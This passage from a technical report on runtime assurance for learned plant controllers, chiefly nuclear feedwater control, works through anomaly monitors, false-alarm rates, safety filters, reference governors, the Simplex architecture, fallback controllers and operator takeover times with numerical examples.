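| Loss of a feed pump | 48%, 55%, 62%, 75%, 90% | 16.7 points |

The networks' outputs agree where the training data were plentiful and can diverge where they were sparse. Engineers could set the threshold at a high percentile of the disagreement measured during normal operation, as they do for the Mahalanobis distance.

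They can also start from the failures they want to catch. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) does this for a learned controller of an electricity network. The method collects situations in which the controller performs clearly worse than a reference controller, then sets the threshold on the model's uncertainty so that only a chosen share of them go undetected. If there were 200 such situations and the owner accepted missing 5%, about ten would be missed. When the uncertainty is above the threshold, a conventional optimiser takes over. A feedwater project would probably have to find the bad situations in a simulator, since few owners would create them in a working plant.

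Disagreement between the networks does not reveal errors that they all share. If the training simulator represents swell inaccurately, all five networks may cut the feedwater at the wrong time, with almost identical outputs.

Other health monitors produce a confidence score. Adelard describes networks that learn to give a score with each output, scores based on the strength of the output signal, and tests of whether the output stays stable when the inputs change slightly. For feedwater, the stability test could change the level reading by 0.1 points and raise an alarm if the valve command moved by several points. This test would be good at finding sensitivity to noise, though it could miss an output that is wrong but stable.

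Adelard warns against treating any confidence score as a probability or using it in reliability calculations. If a controller gave ten commands a second, each with a score of 99.9%, reading the scores as probabilities would imply 864 wrong commands a day. The true number could be zero or many thousands, because the score may reflect only how closely the inputs resemble the training data.

Engineers can calibrate a health monitor's scores by comparing past scores with the controller's actual errors. The calibrated scores are meaningful in conditions similar to those in the past data, but are least trustworthy in unfamiliar ones. Health monitors also usually depend on the AI's own calculations, so a fault in the neural network can affect both the command and its score.

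### Behaviour monitors

Behaviour monitors suit feedwater control well, because engineers can compare the outputs with a simple model of the process and a working conventional controller.

#### Predicted plant response

The first method compares the plant's behaviour with a model's predictions. Suppose the feedwater flow meter reads 2 points too high. After a minute, the simple feedwater model from the assessment predicts a level 1.2 points (0.01 × 2 × 60) higher than the real one, whatever the controller does. If this difference normally has a standard deviation of 0.3 points, 1.2 points is four standard deviations, which is large enough to notice.

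For some models, engineers can calculate the threshold directly. *Sparse Fault Detection in Linear Systems* (2026) derives thresholds that give a chosen false-alarm probability whatever state the system starts in. The probability is correct only if the model is accurate. The simple feedwater model leaves out swell, so a monitor based on it would raise a false alarm at almost every large change in steam demand.

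This comparison can detect faulty sensors, sticking valves and changes in the plant, but not a bad command that the plant carries out correctly. If the controller holds the feedwater 5 points too low, the model predicts the resulting fall in level, so the measured level matches the prediction and the comparison shows no fault.

To detect that, the monitor has to forecast how the command will affect the level. After ten seconds, the level is 43.5% and falling by 3 points a minute. A four-minute forecast gives 31.5%, which is below the 34% alarm level, so the monitor can warn the operators 190 seconds before the existing alarm. But steam flow can also exceed feedwater flow briefly during a normal power increase, so the monitor should check that the forecast stays low before it warns them.

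#### A conventional controller in parallel

Engineers can also run the conventional controller alongside the learned one and compare their commands. For example, if the conventional controller commands 60% and the learned one commands 50%, the monitor raises an alarm. Engineers can set the alarm threshold from the differences recorded during shadow operation.

The conventional controller has to calculate its command independently, because in tracking mode it would agree with a bad command. But independent calculation causes a different problem. Suppose the learned controller holds the level at 42% instead of 44%. With the integral gain of 0.02 from the earlier PID example, the conventional controller adds

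0.02 × 2 × 60 = 2.4 points

to its command every minute. After five minutes, the commands are 12 points further apart, even though the owner may have decided that a 2-point offset is tolerable. Engineers can reset the comparison to the actual valve position every few minutes and use a separate check for a lasting offset in the level.

The threshold also limits how far the learned controller's commands can differ from the conventional controller's. If the learned controller handles swell better, the commands will differ most when steam demand changes, so a tight threshold would disconnect the learned controller just when it is most useful.

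#### Valve reversals

A simple monitor for oscillation counts how often the valve reverses direction. It ignores movements below a set size, so that sensor noise isn't counted, and raises an alarm if there are too many reversals in an hour.

Suppose the valve normally reverses about 20 times an hour, with movements of only 2 or 3 points. In the feedwater assessment, the fast oscillation repeats once a minute and reverses the flow 120 times an hour, so it is easy to detect. The slow one repeats every ten minutes and reverses the flow only 12 times an hour. It would look better than normal on a simple count of reversals, even though it brings the level close to the alarm.

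The monitor therefore needs a second count that includes only large movements. If normal operation almost never reverses the flow by more than 10 points, three such reversals within 20 minutes would reveal the slow oscillation. Repeated changes in demand could produce the same pattern, so the monitor should also check whether steam flow has been rising and falling.

### Missed failures and false alarms

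*Multi-Condition Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems* (2024) defines the false-alarm rate as

false alarms / all checks made in normal conditions

and notes that a high rate can cause frequent, unnecessary shutdowns. *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (2025) describes the cost on each side: false alarms add to operators' work, while missed faults can lead to wrong decisions.

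A rate that looks low in a research paper can be far too high for a plant. Take the monitor that compares predicted and measured level, with one check a minute, or 1,440 a day. If the errors follow a bell curve and every alarm disconnects the learned controller, the results for the faulty flow meter are:

| Threshold, in standard deviations | False-alarm rate per check | False disconnections | Chance of missing the fault on one check |
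|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 1% | 14 a day | 8% |
| 3.3 | 0.1% | 1.4 a day | 24% |
| 3.9 | 0.01% | 1 a week | 46% |
| 4.4 | 0.001% | 1 every 10 weeks | 66% |

Each disconnection changes which controller runs the plant, and this can disturb the plant and may cause a trip. If one in 1,000 disconnections led to a trip, the 1% threshold would cause about five trips a year, and the 0.01% threshold about one every 19 years. In the earlier cost example, the monitor with the 1% threshold would therefore cancel the learned controller's gains.

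Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2026), in *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems*, measured false alarms from fault detectors on a simulated power line. After a fault had cleared, four detectors raised false alarms in only 0.12% to 0.16% of checks, but because they checked every 2.5 milliseconds, between 11% and 19% of the simulated events included at least one false alarm.

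The same tests show why a general accuracy score is a poor guide. Three learned detectors all scored above 0.999, where 1 is perfect, but at similar false-alarm rates one missed a developed fault in 0.007% of checks and another in 2%. The researchers had set each threshold to keep false alarms below 0.1%, but in 17 of 60 tests on new data the rate exceeded that limit, reaching up to 1.9 times the limit. An owner should therefore leave some margin when setting a threshold.

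### Requiring several alarms

A monitor can wait for several alarms before disconnecting the controller. If each check has a 1% false-alarm rate and the checks are independent, three false alarms in a row start at about

0.01³ × 1,440 ≈ 0.0014 times a day

or once in nearly two years, compared with 14 times a day for single alarms.

Waiting for a third alarm delays the fallback. With one check a minute, the third alarm comes two to three minutes after the fault begins, even if the monitor detects the fault at every check. When the flow is 5 points too low, this still leaves about five minutes for the fallback. When the valve closes fully, the reactor trips long before the third alarm, so the monitor is useless.

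A single missed check also restarts the count. At the 1% threshold, the monitor detects the faulty flow meter on 92% of checks, so the chance of three alarms in the first three checks is only 79%. Requiring three alarms in any five checks raises the chance of detection within five minutes above 99%. False disconnections then happen about once every four months.

These figures are optimistic because false alarms tend to come in groups. A swell that the model does not predict may last for several minutes and cause an alarm on every check. If each false alarm has a 50% chance of being followed by another at the next check, and the overall rate is still 1%, there are about seven groups of false alarms a day, and a quarter of them last for at least three checks. The monitor then disconnects the controller about twice a day instead of once in two years.

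Checking more often, such as three times in three seconds, would shorten the delay but not solve this, because all three checks would probably pick up the same noise or the same swell. Oelhaf and colleagues found that false alarms clustered after a fault, probably because the electrical disturbance had not fully died away. Engineers therefore have to measure false disconnections over long periods that include power changes, and cannot calculate them from the rate for a single check.

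### Independence from the controller

A monitor is much less useful if the fault that misleads the controller also misleads the monitor. In the earlier example, monitors caught 95% of the learned controller's two trip-causing commands a year, leaving one trip in ten years. Suppose that a shared sensor causes 20% of the bad commands and also blinds the monitor. The share of bad commands that the monitor misses is now

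0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 24%

and the reactor trips about once every two years.

Sensors are only one of the things that a monitor and a controller can share:

| Monitor | A fault that could defeat it along with the controller | A more independent design |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from training data | A level sensor was already reading high when the plant recorded the data | Check the records against another level sensor |
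| Disagreement among models | All the models trained on a simulator with the wrong swell | Train some of them on a different simulator |
| Predicted plant response | The level sensor sticks, and the monitor uses the same reading | Give the monitor its own level sensor |
| Conventional controller in parallel | Both controllers use the same false reading | Give each one a different sensor |
| Valve reversals | The valve's position signal freezes, so the count stays at zero | Count reversals in the feedwater flow as well |

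The monitor should also run on a separate computer from the controller, because a single crash or overloaded network connection can stop both if they share a computer. It needs its own power supply and heartbeat signal, and the plant should raise an alarm if the heartbeat stops. The conventional methods are also easier to keep independent than a second neural network, although Adelard accepts that some AI systems may be so complex that only another AI system can monitor them.

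An independent monitor can itself cause a failure. At Rancho Seco, a single faulty monitor switched off every power supply to the control system. Requiring two of three monitors to agree before disconnecting the controller would prevent one faulty monitor from doing so, but only if the three do not share a sensor or power supply.

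## Output limits and fallback controllers

A bad command starts moving the valve before a monitor detects it. An output limit restricts how far the plant can drift before a fallback controller takes over. A tighter limit gives the monitor and the fallback more time to act, but it also reduces how much the learned controller can improve on a conventional one.

### Limits on the size and speed of commands

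The simplest output limit is a fixed range. Adelard describes three ways to enforce one. The output format can make values outside the range impossible to express, conventional hardware or software can cap the output, or a physical stop can keep a valve from opening too far. A physical stop keeps working even if every computer fails, but it is the hardest to adjust.

A fixed range suits feedwater poorly, because the right flow at 20% power is far too low at full power. A limit that follows steam flow works better:

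steam flow − 20 ≤ feedwater flow command ≤ steam flow + 20

In the assessment's simple feedwater model, each point of difference between steam and feedwater flow changes the level by 0.01 points a second. With this limit, a bad command can move the level by at most 0.2 points a second. The earlier examples left out a second low-level trip in the Westinghouse design. According to the NRC manual, the reactor trips at 25% instead of 21% if the instruments also show more steam leaving than feedwater arriving. Too little feedwater causes this mismatch, so the operators have 45 seconds between the 34% alarm and the reactor trip, compared with 9 seconds if the valve can close fully.

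Engineers can also limit how quickly the command changes. Suppose the limit is one point of flow a second and the network suddenly commands zero flow at full power. After six seconds the level has fallen by

0.01 × 6² / 2 = 0.18 points

and without the limit it would have fallen by 6. In *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors*, where reinforcement learning chooses power targets for a simulated reactor, the control rods can move at only about 0.3 millimetres a second. That corresponds to 5% of full power a minute, however large a change the learned part commands.

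A speed limit can block a command the plant needs. If steam flow drops to 5% after a reactor trip and feedwater can fall by only one percentage point per second, the level reaches 78% in 48 seconds and the feedwater shuts off. The trip signal therefore has to bypass the speed limit.

Neither limit uses a plant model while the plant runs, but engineers need one to choose the numbers. If the real level responds twice as fast as the model predicts, a 20-point limit lets the level change by 0.4 points a second instead of 0.2. A limit that follows steam flow also depends on the steam flow meter. If the meter reads 70% when the true flow is 100%, the limit holds feedwater at or below 90%, and the level falls even though the learned controller's output is correct.

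### Learned corrections to a conventional controller

A second way to restrict the network is the 5-point correction from the assessment, which leaves the PID controller in charge:

command = PID command + correction, where −5 ≤ correction ≤ 5

If someone disconnects the network, its correction goes to zero and the loop keeps working. The Framatome study used a more elaborate version of this arrangement, in which an optimiser improved the neural network's first guess.

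The PID controller's integral term gradually cancels a constant wrong correction, but it cannot cancel one that changes quickly. A correction that flips between +5 and −5 every 30 seconds would by itself move the level by 0.75 points either way. The movement could be several times larger if the flips match the loop's natural frequency. Engineers can measure this amplification by adding small oscillations at different frequencies to the command and recording the response.

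This arrangement needs no plant model during operation, but the PID controller's tuning has to suit the real plant. A correction that responds to the level also acts like a change in the PID gains, so it can make a stable loop oscillate. The 5-point limit keeps that oscillation from growing indefinitely if the PID loop is stable on its own.

### Reference governors

Some learned controllers choose setpoints and leave a PID controller to drive the valve. A reference governor can check each new setpoint before the PID controller receives it. Oveissi and Goel (2026), in *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control*, give the classical rule:

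new setpoint = old setpoint + κ × (requested setpoint − old setpoint)

The governor predicts the plant's response for different values of κ between 0 and 1 and uses the largest value for which the predicted response satisfies every constraint. The requested setpoint passes unchanged when κ = 1, and the old setpoint stays in place when κ = 0.

Suppose the feedwater setpoint is 44%, the learned controller requests 30%, and the level must stay above the 34% alarm. The model predicts that the PID controller will overshoot any change by 20%. The governor then needs

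44 − 1.2 × 14κ ≥ 34

which gives κ ≈ 0.6 and a setpoint of 35.7%.

The prediction requires a model of the plant and the PID controller working together, and the loop must already be stable. If the real overshoot is 30%, the level in this example dips to 33.2% and the alarm sounds. A robust governor allows for prediction errors like this by tightening the constraint, as *CPU- and GPU-Based Parallelization of the Robust Reference Governor* (2025) describes. Requiring the predicted level to stay above 35% would have kept the real level just above 34%.

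Researchers have proposed reference governors for advanced reactors, so far mainly in simulation. In *Design of a Supervisory Control System for Autonomous Operation of Advanced Reactors* (2022), the governor passes approved setpoints to ordinary PID loops. *Numerical Demonstration of Multiple Actuator Constraint Enforcement Algorithm* (2022) applies a variant to a molten salt loop and points out that an operator can switch the governor off and still control the plant.

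The simulated reactor with learned power targets shows how a small model error can make a governor fail. The governor was supposed to keep the temperature at a heat exchanger's outlet below 890 kelvin, and it correctly reduced a power target that would have broken this constraint. But its fast approximate model slightly underestimated the temperature while the power was changing, and in a more detailed simulation the temperature still crossed the limit.

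Keeping the old setpoint is normally safe, because the governor has already found that it satisfies the constraints. Oveissi and Goel explain that when the model changes during operation, the old setpoint may break a constraint under the new model. Their governor searches all permitted setpoints, including ones further from the request than the old setpoint. If none satisfies every constraint, it uses the one with the smallest predicted violation. This method worked in three simulated examples, but Oveissi and Goel do not prove that it always will. An owner who updates the governor's model as the plant ages therefore has to check that a safe setpoint still exists after each update.

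### Safety filters

A safety filter changes a command only when a constraint requires it, and by as little as possible. Despite the name, it does not have to be part of a plant's safety system.

Many filters use a control barrier function, h(x), which measures how much room is left before the plant reaches a limit. Here x is the state of the plant, and h is zero at the limit and positive on the safe side of it. The plant follows

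dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

where f describes how the plant changes by itself and g describes the effect of the command u. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) gives the condition that every command has to satisfy:

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

The first term is the rate at which the room grows or shrinks. The function α is zero at the limit and increases with h. The plant may therefore approach the limit, but more and more slowly, and it cannot cross. The filter finds the u that

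minimises (u − learned command)², subject to the barrier condition

For a level that must stay above 30%, h is the level minus 30. With α(h) = 0.02h and the simple feedwater model, the condition becomes

feedwater flow ≥ steam flow − 2 × (level − 30)

At full power and a level of 44%, the filter accepts any command above 72%. At a level of 35%, the minimum is 90%, so the filter would raise an 80% command to 90%. At a level of 30%, feedwater has to match steam flow.

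The filter needs a model that is accurate from moment to moment. If the steam flow meter reads 5 points low, the level in this example settles at 27.5%, below the intended limit. The filter also needs equipment that can carry out its commands. If a feed pump fails, the plant may be able to supply only 60% flow when the condition requires 90%, so no valid command exists.

A filter can also satisfy the constraint while leaving the plant poorly controlled. If the network keeps commanding 80% flow at full power, the filter lets the level sink towards 30% and holds it there, 14 points below its setpoint. The plant should raise an alarm when the filter intervenes for long. Adding a filter can also disrupt a controller that works. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) notes that a filter can create new conditions in which the plant comes to rest away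 from its target. *Advanced safety filter based on SOS Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions* (2024) describes one remedy, a filter that leaves the existing controller's commands unchanged throughout a region around the normal operating point.

Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, describe how a filter can keep the constrained quantity within its limit while an unconstrained quantity grows without bound. They derive conditions that rule this out and advise designers to check them before using a filter.

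Steam generators need that check because the measured level initially moves in the opposite direction to the mass of water. Suppose a filter enforces an upper limit on the measured level, and a rise in steam demand causes swell. The filter reduces the feedwater and keeps the measured level within its limit, but the steam generator is losing water. When the swell passes, the level can drop towards the reactor trip setpoint. A feedwater filter therefore needs a constraint on the estimated mass of water as well as on the measured level, and estimating the mass requires a model of swell.

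### The Simplex architecture

Limits and filters modify the learned controller's commands. The Simplex architecture instead replaces the learned controller when necessary. It has an untrusted controller that performs well, a simple trusted controller, and logic that switches to the trusted controller while that controller can still recover the plant.

The idea came from industry's difficulty in upgrading software. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a factory manager who refused an improvement to the process because the last software change had stopped production. They built a demonstration in which visitors could put any bug into the software balancing an upside-down pendulum. The new software could improve the balancing but could not make it worse.

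Sha set out the general principle in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as combining two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

Ordinary redundancy uses identical computers, which fail together if they share a software error. In Simplex, the two controllers can give different commands as long as both meet the plant's basic requirements. Sha and colleagues compare this to an aircraft's oxygen mask, which works less well than a pressurised cabin but keeps the passengers alive.

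### Defining the recoverable set

The switching logic has to know which plant conditions the trusted controller can recover from. Engineers can define this set with a Lyapunov function, a single number V, calculated from the plant's state, that keeps falling while the trusted controller is in charge. It behaves like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. If V starts below some value c, it stays below c, so the plant can never leave the set

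{x : V(x) ≤ c}

Engineers choose c so that every condition in the set satisfies the plant's constraints. V often has the form V(x) = xᵀPx, where the matrix P determines the shape of the bowl.

For feedwater, let e be the level minus its setpoint of 44%, and m the feedwater flow minus the steam flow. Suppose the plant is at a steady 60% power and the trusted controller adjusts the flow so that

de/dt = 0.01m

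dm/dt = −e − 0.2m

The first equation is the simple feedwater model, and the second is the control law. One suitable Lyapunov function is

V = 2e² + 0.1em + 0.01m²

Differentiating it and substituting the two equations gives

dV/dt = −0.1e² − 0.003m²

which is negative unless both the level error and the flow mismatch are zero. Setting c = 175 keeps the level within 10 points of the setpoint, and so above the 34% alarm.

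Suppose a bad command makes the feedwater flow 40 points too low. The level falls by 0.4 points a second, and V reaches 175 after about 20 seconds, when the level is 8 points low. If switching takes one second, the logic has to trigger it within 19 seconds. The level then bottoms out at 35.4% in this model, so the calculation is slightly cautious.

The set has to be smaller at full power because the pumps can then supply at most 20 points more than the steam flow, and the trusted controller would sometimes need more. The guarantee also fails if the real valve is slower than the modeled one, because V may then rise when it should fall.

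This switching rule checks whether the plant can still recover, not whether a command is right, so it lets the learned controller make a 40-point error for 19 seconds. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) therefore add a second rule that switches when a monitor detects a problem. An owner could do the same with the monitors described earlier, leaving the recoverable set as the last point at which to switch.

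### Recent work on runtime assurance

Simplex is a runtime assurance method, meaning that it supervises an unverified controller while the controller runs. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) compares Simplex with several alternatives.

Blending mixes the two controllers' commands and gives the trusted one more weight as the plant approaches a limit. It avoids a sudden switch, but the commands can partly cancel each other, and the mixture's stability is hard to prove. Reachability analysis calculates every condition the plant could reach in the next few seconds. It can allow the learned controller more freedom, but the calculation may be too slow for a plant computer. Safety filters can turn on and off rapidly near a limit and wear out equipment.

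Simplex needs less calculation during operation, but its recoverable set is often too small, so the logic switches to the fallback controller earlier than necessary. A Lyapunov function with a fixed matrix gives an ellipsoidal set, and the true set may have a different shape. A single set that covers all operating conditions must also suit the worst of them.

Jäger and colleagues do most of the computation in advance, dividing the possible operating conditions into small ranges and calculating a recoverable set for each. A version for feedwater control might have separate sets for 20%, 60% and 100% power. During operation, the logic combines the sets that apply to the current conditions. It can also select among several trusted controllers, for example to recover faster.

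They tested the method on a wheeled robot following a path, first in two kinds of simulation and then on the real machine. The method kept the robot within its limits when they injected faults and when a neural network trained by imitation was driving. The switching decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. A feedwater controller that acts ten times a second has 100 milliseconds for each cycle, so the calculation time would not be an obstacle.

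The robot is much easier to model than a steam generator. Its path-following problem has two main quantities, distance from the path and error in direction. A steam generator model has to include water mass, pressure, bubbles and pump behaviour, and each added quantity makes the advance calculations harder.

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies Simplex to two systems that use deep learning and stresses that each needs its own switching rule. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier variant in which the trusted controller sends some information to the complex one to avoid unnecessary fallbacks. In a power plant, such a link would need the same scrutiny as any other connection between the two controllers, because a fault could spread through it.

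### Whether a conventional backup exists

Adelard expects most AI systems to hand over to a person because it thinks a conventional backup will often be unavailable. Simplex sets a lower standard for the backup, since the trusted controller does not have to do everything the advanced one does (*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, 2026). A PID controller that is worse at handling swell or wastes some steam is still a good fallback if it keeps the plant within its limits.

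Many plant loops already have a fallback controller, including feedwater loops and any loop in which the network only chooses setpoints. Adelard's view is right for cases like the ENEOS distillation column, where only an operator could take over.

An existing PID backup can also become inadequate. If an owner installs a learned controller so that the plant can change power faster, the PID controller may be unable to take over in the middle of a fast change. The owner then has to restrict operation to conditions from which the PID controller can recover, which gives up some of the added speed. The PID tuning can also become outdated as valves wear, and nobody will notice if the PID controller never runs. Scheduled periods of PID control would reveal outdated tuning and provide data for comparing the two controllers.

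### Choosing a fallback action

The right fallback depends on what has failed:

| Fallback | When it works well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last output | The computer stops while the plant is steady | The held command may already be wrong, or become wrong when steam demand changes |
| Revert to PID | The learned controller gives a bad command and the sensors are healthy | The PID controller may follow the same false reading |
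| Reduce power | The plant has lost a pump or other capacity | It takes time and initially lowers the measured level |
| Go to manual | Sensors disagree and the plant is changing slowly | An operator has to be ready and correctly informed |
| Trip | Nothing else can keep the plant within its limits | It stops the plant's output and places a demand on safety systems |

Reverting to PID is the best first choice for most bad feedwater commands, because it is automatic and responds to changes in the plant. If a false level reading caused the bad command, the PID controller needs a different sensor, or it will repeat the error.

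Holding the last output works better when the computer has crashed than when it has been issuing bad commands. If the learned controller has just set the flow 5 points too low, holding that command leads to a reactor trip in less than eight minutes. Holding the average command from a few minutes earlier avoids this, but only if steam demand has not changed since. A preset position does not adjust to the plant's condition, as the half-open valves at Rancho Seco showed.

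The plant can also combine these actions, for example by reverting to PID and reducing power after the loss of a feed pump. If level sensors give conflicting readings, the plant might hold the output while an operator finds out which reading is correct. An automatic trip has to remain available throughout, independent of the learned controller and of every fallback.

### Bumpless transfer and integrator windup

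Switching controllers can disturb the plant even when both work, because their commands may differ at that moment. Bumpless transfer avoids a jump by starting the PID controller from the current valve position. Tracking mode does the same for the backup computer in Brookhaven's study.

The commands often differ because of integrator windup, in which the PID controller's integral term keeps accumulating error while its commands have no effect. In the earlier example of a level held 2 points below the setpoint, an integral gain of 0.02 per second added 2.4 points to the unused PID command every minute. After an hour, this adds 144 points, and the valve would open fully at the switch. Windup can also occur after the switch if an output limit stops the valve from following the PID command.

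Engineers prevent windup by feeding the difference between the actual and calculated commands back into the integral term, I:

dI/dt = KI · e + (actual command − PID command) / T

Here e is the setpoint minus the level, KI is the integral gain, and T is a time that the engineer chooses. In the example above, with T = 20 seconds, the PID command settles only

0.02 × 2 × 20 = 0.8 points

from the actual one.

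A smooth takeover is the wrong aim when the actual command is bad. In the example where the flow is 40 points too low, suppose a PID controller takes over smoothly after six seconds, using the proportional and integral gains from the earlier PID example and no flow measurements. It raises the flow slowly from the bad starting point, and the level falls by 14.5 points, well past the alarm, before it recovers. If the fallback instead matches feedwater flow to steam flow within ten seconds, the level falls by only 4.4 points.

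The plant therefore needs two kinds of transfer. When someone disconnects a learned controller that is working properly for maintenance, the PID controller should start from the present command. When a monitor has found the command to be bad, the fallback should move quickly to its own command, calculated from the measured steam flow. This calculation must not track the learned controller, and engineers can also use it to detect bad commands.

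### Preventing repeated switching

Once the fallback has restored the level, the switching logic may detect normal conditions and reconnect the learned controller. The cycle starts again if the original fault is still there. If the fault triggers the fallback after 20 seconds and recovery takes 100 seconds, the plant would go through 30 cycles an hour.

Engineers can prevent this with a few rules:

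- The condition for returning is stricter than the condition for leaving. In the Lyapunov example, the logic might switch to the fallback when V rises above 140 and allow a return only when V is below 20.
- The fallback stays in control for a minimum time, such as ten minutes. This alone would still allow about six cycles an hour with the same fault.
- After two or three switches in a day, the learned controller stays disconnected until an engineer has found the cause.

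A minimum time between switches also matters when the logic chooses among several trusted controllers. Jäger and colleagues explain that switching between controllers that are each stable can still make a system unstable. One way to rule this out is to wait long enough after each switch for the disturbance it causes to die away.

Reconnection should happen in stages. Sha and colleagues describe a procedure in which the new controller first receives live data and calculates commands that the plant does not use. The software waits for those commands to settle, then turns the old controller off and the new one on. If the change fails, the system returns to the old controller.

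### How far the level falls before the fallback takes effect

The limits, the monitor and the fallback together determine how much of the margin to a trip a failure uses up. Suppose a bad command makes the level drift down at 0.4 points a second, which corresponds to a flow mismatch of 40 points. A monitor takes 5 seconds to detect it, the switch takes 1 second, and the fallback then returns the valve steadily to balance over 10 seconds. The level falls at the full rate for 6 seconds and at half that rate, on average, for the next 10:

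0.4 × 6 + 0.4 × 10 / 2 = 2.4 + 2.0 = 4.4 points

The level stops falling at 39.6%, and the fallback then has to supply extra water to bring it back to 44%.

The general formula is

fall in level = drift rate × (detection time + switching time + half the return time)

Halving the permitted flow mismatch halves the drift rate, and so halves the fall to 2.2 points. The table uses the same switching and return times throughout:

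| Permitted flow mismatch | Fall in level with 5 s detection | Longest detection time to stay above 34% | Longest detection time to stay above 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 11 points | 4 s | 13 s |
| 40 points | 4.4 points | 19 s | 41 s |
| 20 points | 2.2 points | 44 s | 89 s |
| 10 points | 1.1 points | 94 s | 184 s |

The last column uses the 25% trip, which leaves a margin of 19 points from the normal level.

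A monitor that checks once a minute and waits for three alarms in a row needs two to three minutes. Of the four limits in the table, only the 10-point one leaves enough time, and the low-level alarm would still sound first.

### Allowing for shrink and swell

The calculation assumes that the measured level follows the amount of water in the steam generator. Shrink and swell can make this assumption false for about a minute at any stage of the failure.

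Swell can hide the start of the problem. Suppose steam demand rises just as the bad command begins, and swell adds 3 points to the measured level. At 0.4 points a second, the loss of water takes 7.5 seconds to cancel that rise. A monitor that relies on the level may then need 12.5 seconds instead of 5, and the total loss becomes

0.4 × (12.5 + 1 + 5) = 7.4 points

When the swell passes, the measured level drops quickly to 36.6%. A monitor that compares steam flow with feedwater flow would avoid this delay, because it does not depend on the level.

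Shrink can make the fallback appear to fail. Extra feedwater is cooler than the water already in the steam generator, so it collapses some of the bubbles and the measured level drops at first. Reducing power has a similar effect, because steam demand falls. If shrink takes 5 points off the reading in the original example, the lowest measured level is

44 − 4.4 − 5 = 34.6%

If the learned controller had also let the level settle 2 points low, the reading would be 32.6%. The steam generator may hold enough water in both cases, but the alarms and trips respond to the measured level. Engineers therefore have to add the largest credible shrink, the normal level error and the sensor error to the calculated fall, and check the total in a simulator that models all of them.

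Shrink and swell are most troublesome at low power. Control Global explains that the steam and feedwater flows are then below the range of the flow meters, so the controller can use only the level measurement. Neither an output limit based on steam flow nor a fallback that matches feedwater to steam can work there. The simplest solution is to keep the learned controller disconnected below 15% power, where the Westinghouse three-element scheme also stops. As power falls towards 15%, the learned controller should hand over control before the flow readings become unreliable.

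## Handing control to operators

Some learned controllers have no automatic fallback, and an automatic fallback can fail. In either case, an operator has to take over by hand. This works only if the operator can finish before the plant reaches a limit, so the plant's owner has to compare the time a takeover needs with the time available.

### Takeover time

To take over, an operator has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, decide what to do, and do it. Adelard divides the handling of AI errors into finer steps, with separate steps for preventing further harm and for explaining the error. This distinction is useful in a control room because an operator can often disconnect a controller before anyone knows why it failed.

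Suppose the low-level alarm is the first sign of a feedwater fault. The operator takes 10 seconds to notice it, 60 to confirm that feedwater is short and that the sensors agree, 15 to choose manual control, and 15 to select it and open the valve. These figures are illustrative and add up to 100 seconds. In the simple feedwater model, the time between the 34% alarm and the 25% trip depends on the fault:

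| Fault at full power | Fall in level per second | Time from alarm to trip | Is 100 seconds quick enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve closes fully | 1 point | 9 s | No |
| Flow 20 points too low | 0.2 points | 45 s | No |
| Flow 5 points too low | 0.05 points | 180 s | Yes |

Even the slowest of these faults leaves little margin. After 100 seconds the level is 29%. If the extra feedwater then causes 5 points of shrink, the reading drops to 24%, close to the 21% trip that still applies once the flow has recovered. An operator who mistakes the shrink for a failed takeover may open the valve much too far. The earlier warning from the forecasting monitor described above would add 190 seconds, which would help more than a faster response from the operator.

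A slow response by operators does far less harm when the controller is only tuning efficiency. Suppose a learned controller chooses poor air settings for a coal boiler that burns 200 tonnes an hour, and coal use rises by 0.7%. If the operators take two hours to notice, the plant wastes 2.8 tonnes of coal. The wasted coal is the only consequence as long as pressures, temperatures and emissions stay within their limits.

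Researchers can measure parts of a takeover. *ATIM* (2026) models how long operators take to act in digital nuclear control rooms, based on experiments in which students and experienced operators followed a written procedure and checked readings on a screen. These tasks involve searching, reading and moving a cursor, but little of the diagnosis, which is probably the slowest step when a controller fails in an unfamiliar way.

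### How feedwater faults affect the displays

Brookhaven followed its reliability study of digital feedwater control with one about the operators. In *The Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems on Human-system Interfaces*, O'Hara, Gunther and Martinez-Guridi (2010) worked out how each of 22 faults in the inputs and outputs of the main valve's controller would affect the control room displays, assuming full power and automatic control. This was a desk analysis without operators.

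Five of the faults end automatic control of the valve. The control room displays show some information about each of these faults, but none of the faults sets off an alarm, so the operators may not notice straight away. In three of the five cases, the operators also have to control the valve from the standby controller instead of the usual one. The feedwater computers' own screens go blank after about ten minutes if nobody uses them, but a touch or a deviation alarm brings them back.

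The other 17 faults leave automatic control working. Eight of these produce no sign in the control room, and an undetected fault can make a later failure worse. One of the 17 only makes the level display on the valve controller drop to zero. Automatic control still works correctly because it does not use that reading. An operator who believed the display could add feedwater until the plant tripped on high level. O'Hara and colleagues consider this unlikely, since other instruments would show the true level.

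Real plants have had similar failures. At one, a power supply in the digital feedwater system had weakened until it could not carry the load alone, but its status light still showed normal. When the second supply failed, both turbine-driven feed pumps tripped, the motor-driven pump did not start, and the reactor tripped on low level. At another plant, the alarm panel locked up, and the operators worked without it for more than an hour. One of them discovered the failure when a printer recorded an alarm that the panel had not shown.

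O'Hara and colleagues recommend an alarm whenever a loop changes between automatic and manual control. They also recommend extending the FMEA to cover each fault's effects on the displays. *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (O'Hara, Gunther and colleagues, 2025) provides later guidance for NRC reviewers on the same problem.

### Experiments on takeovers

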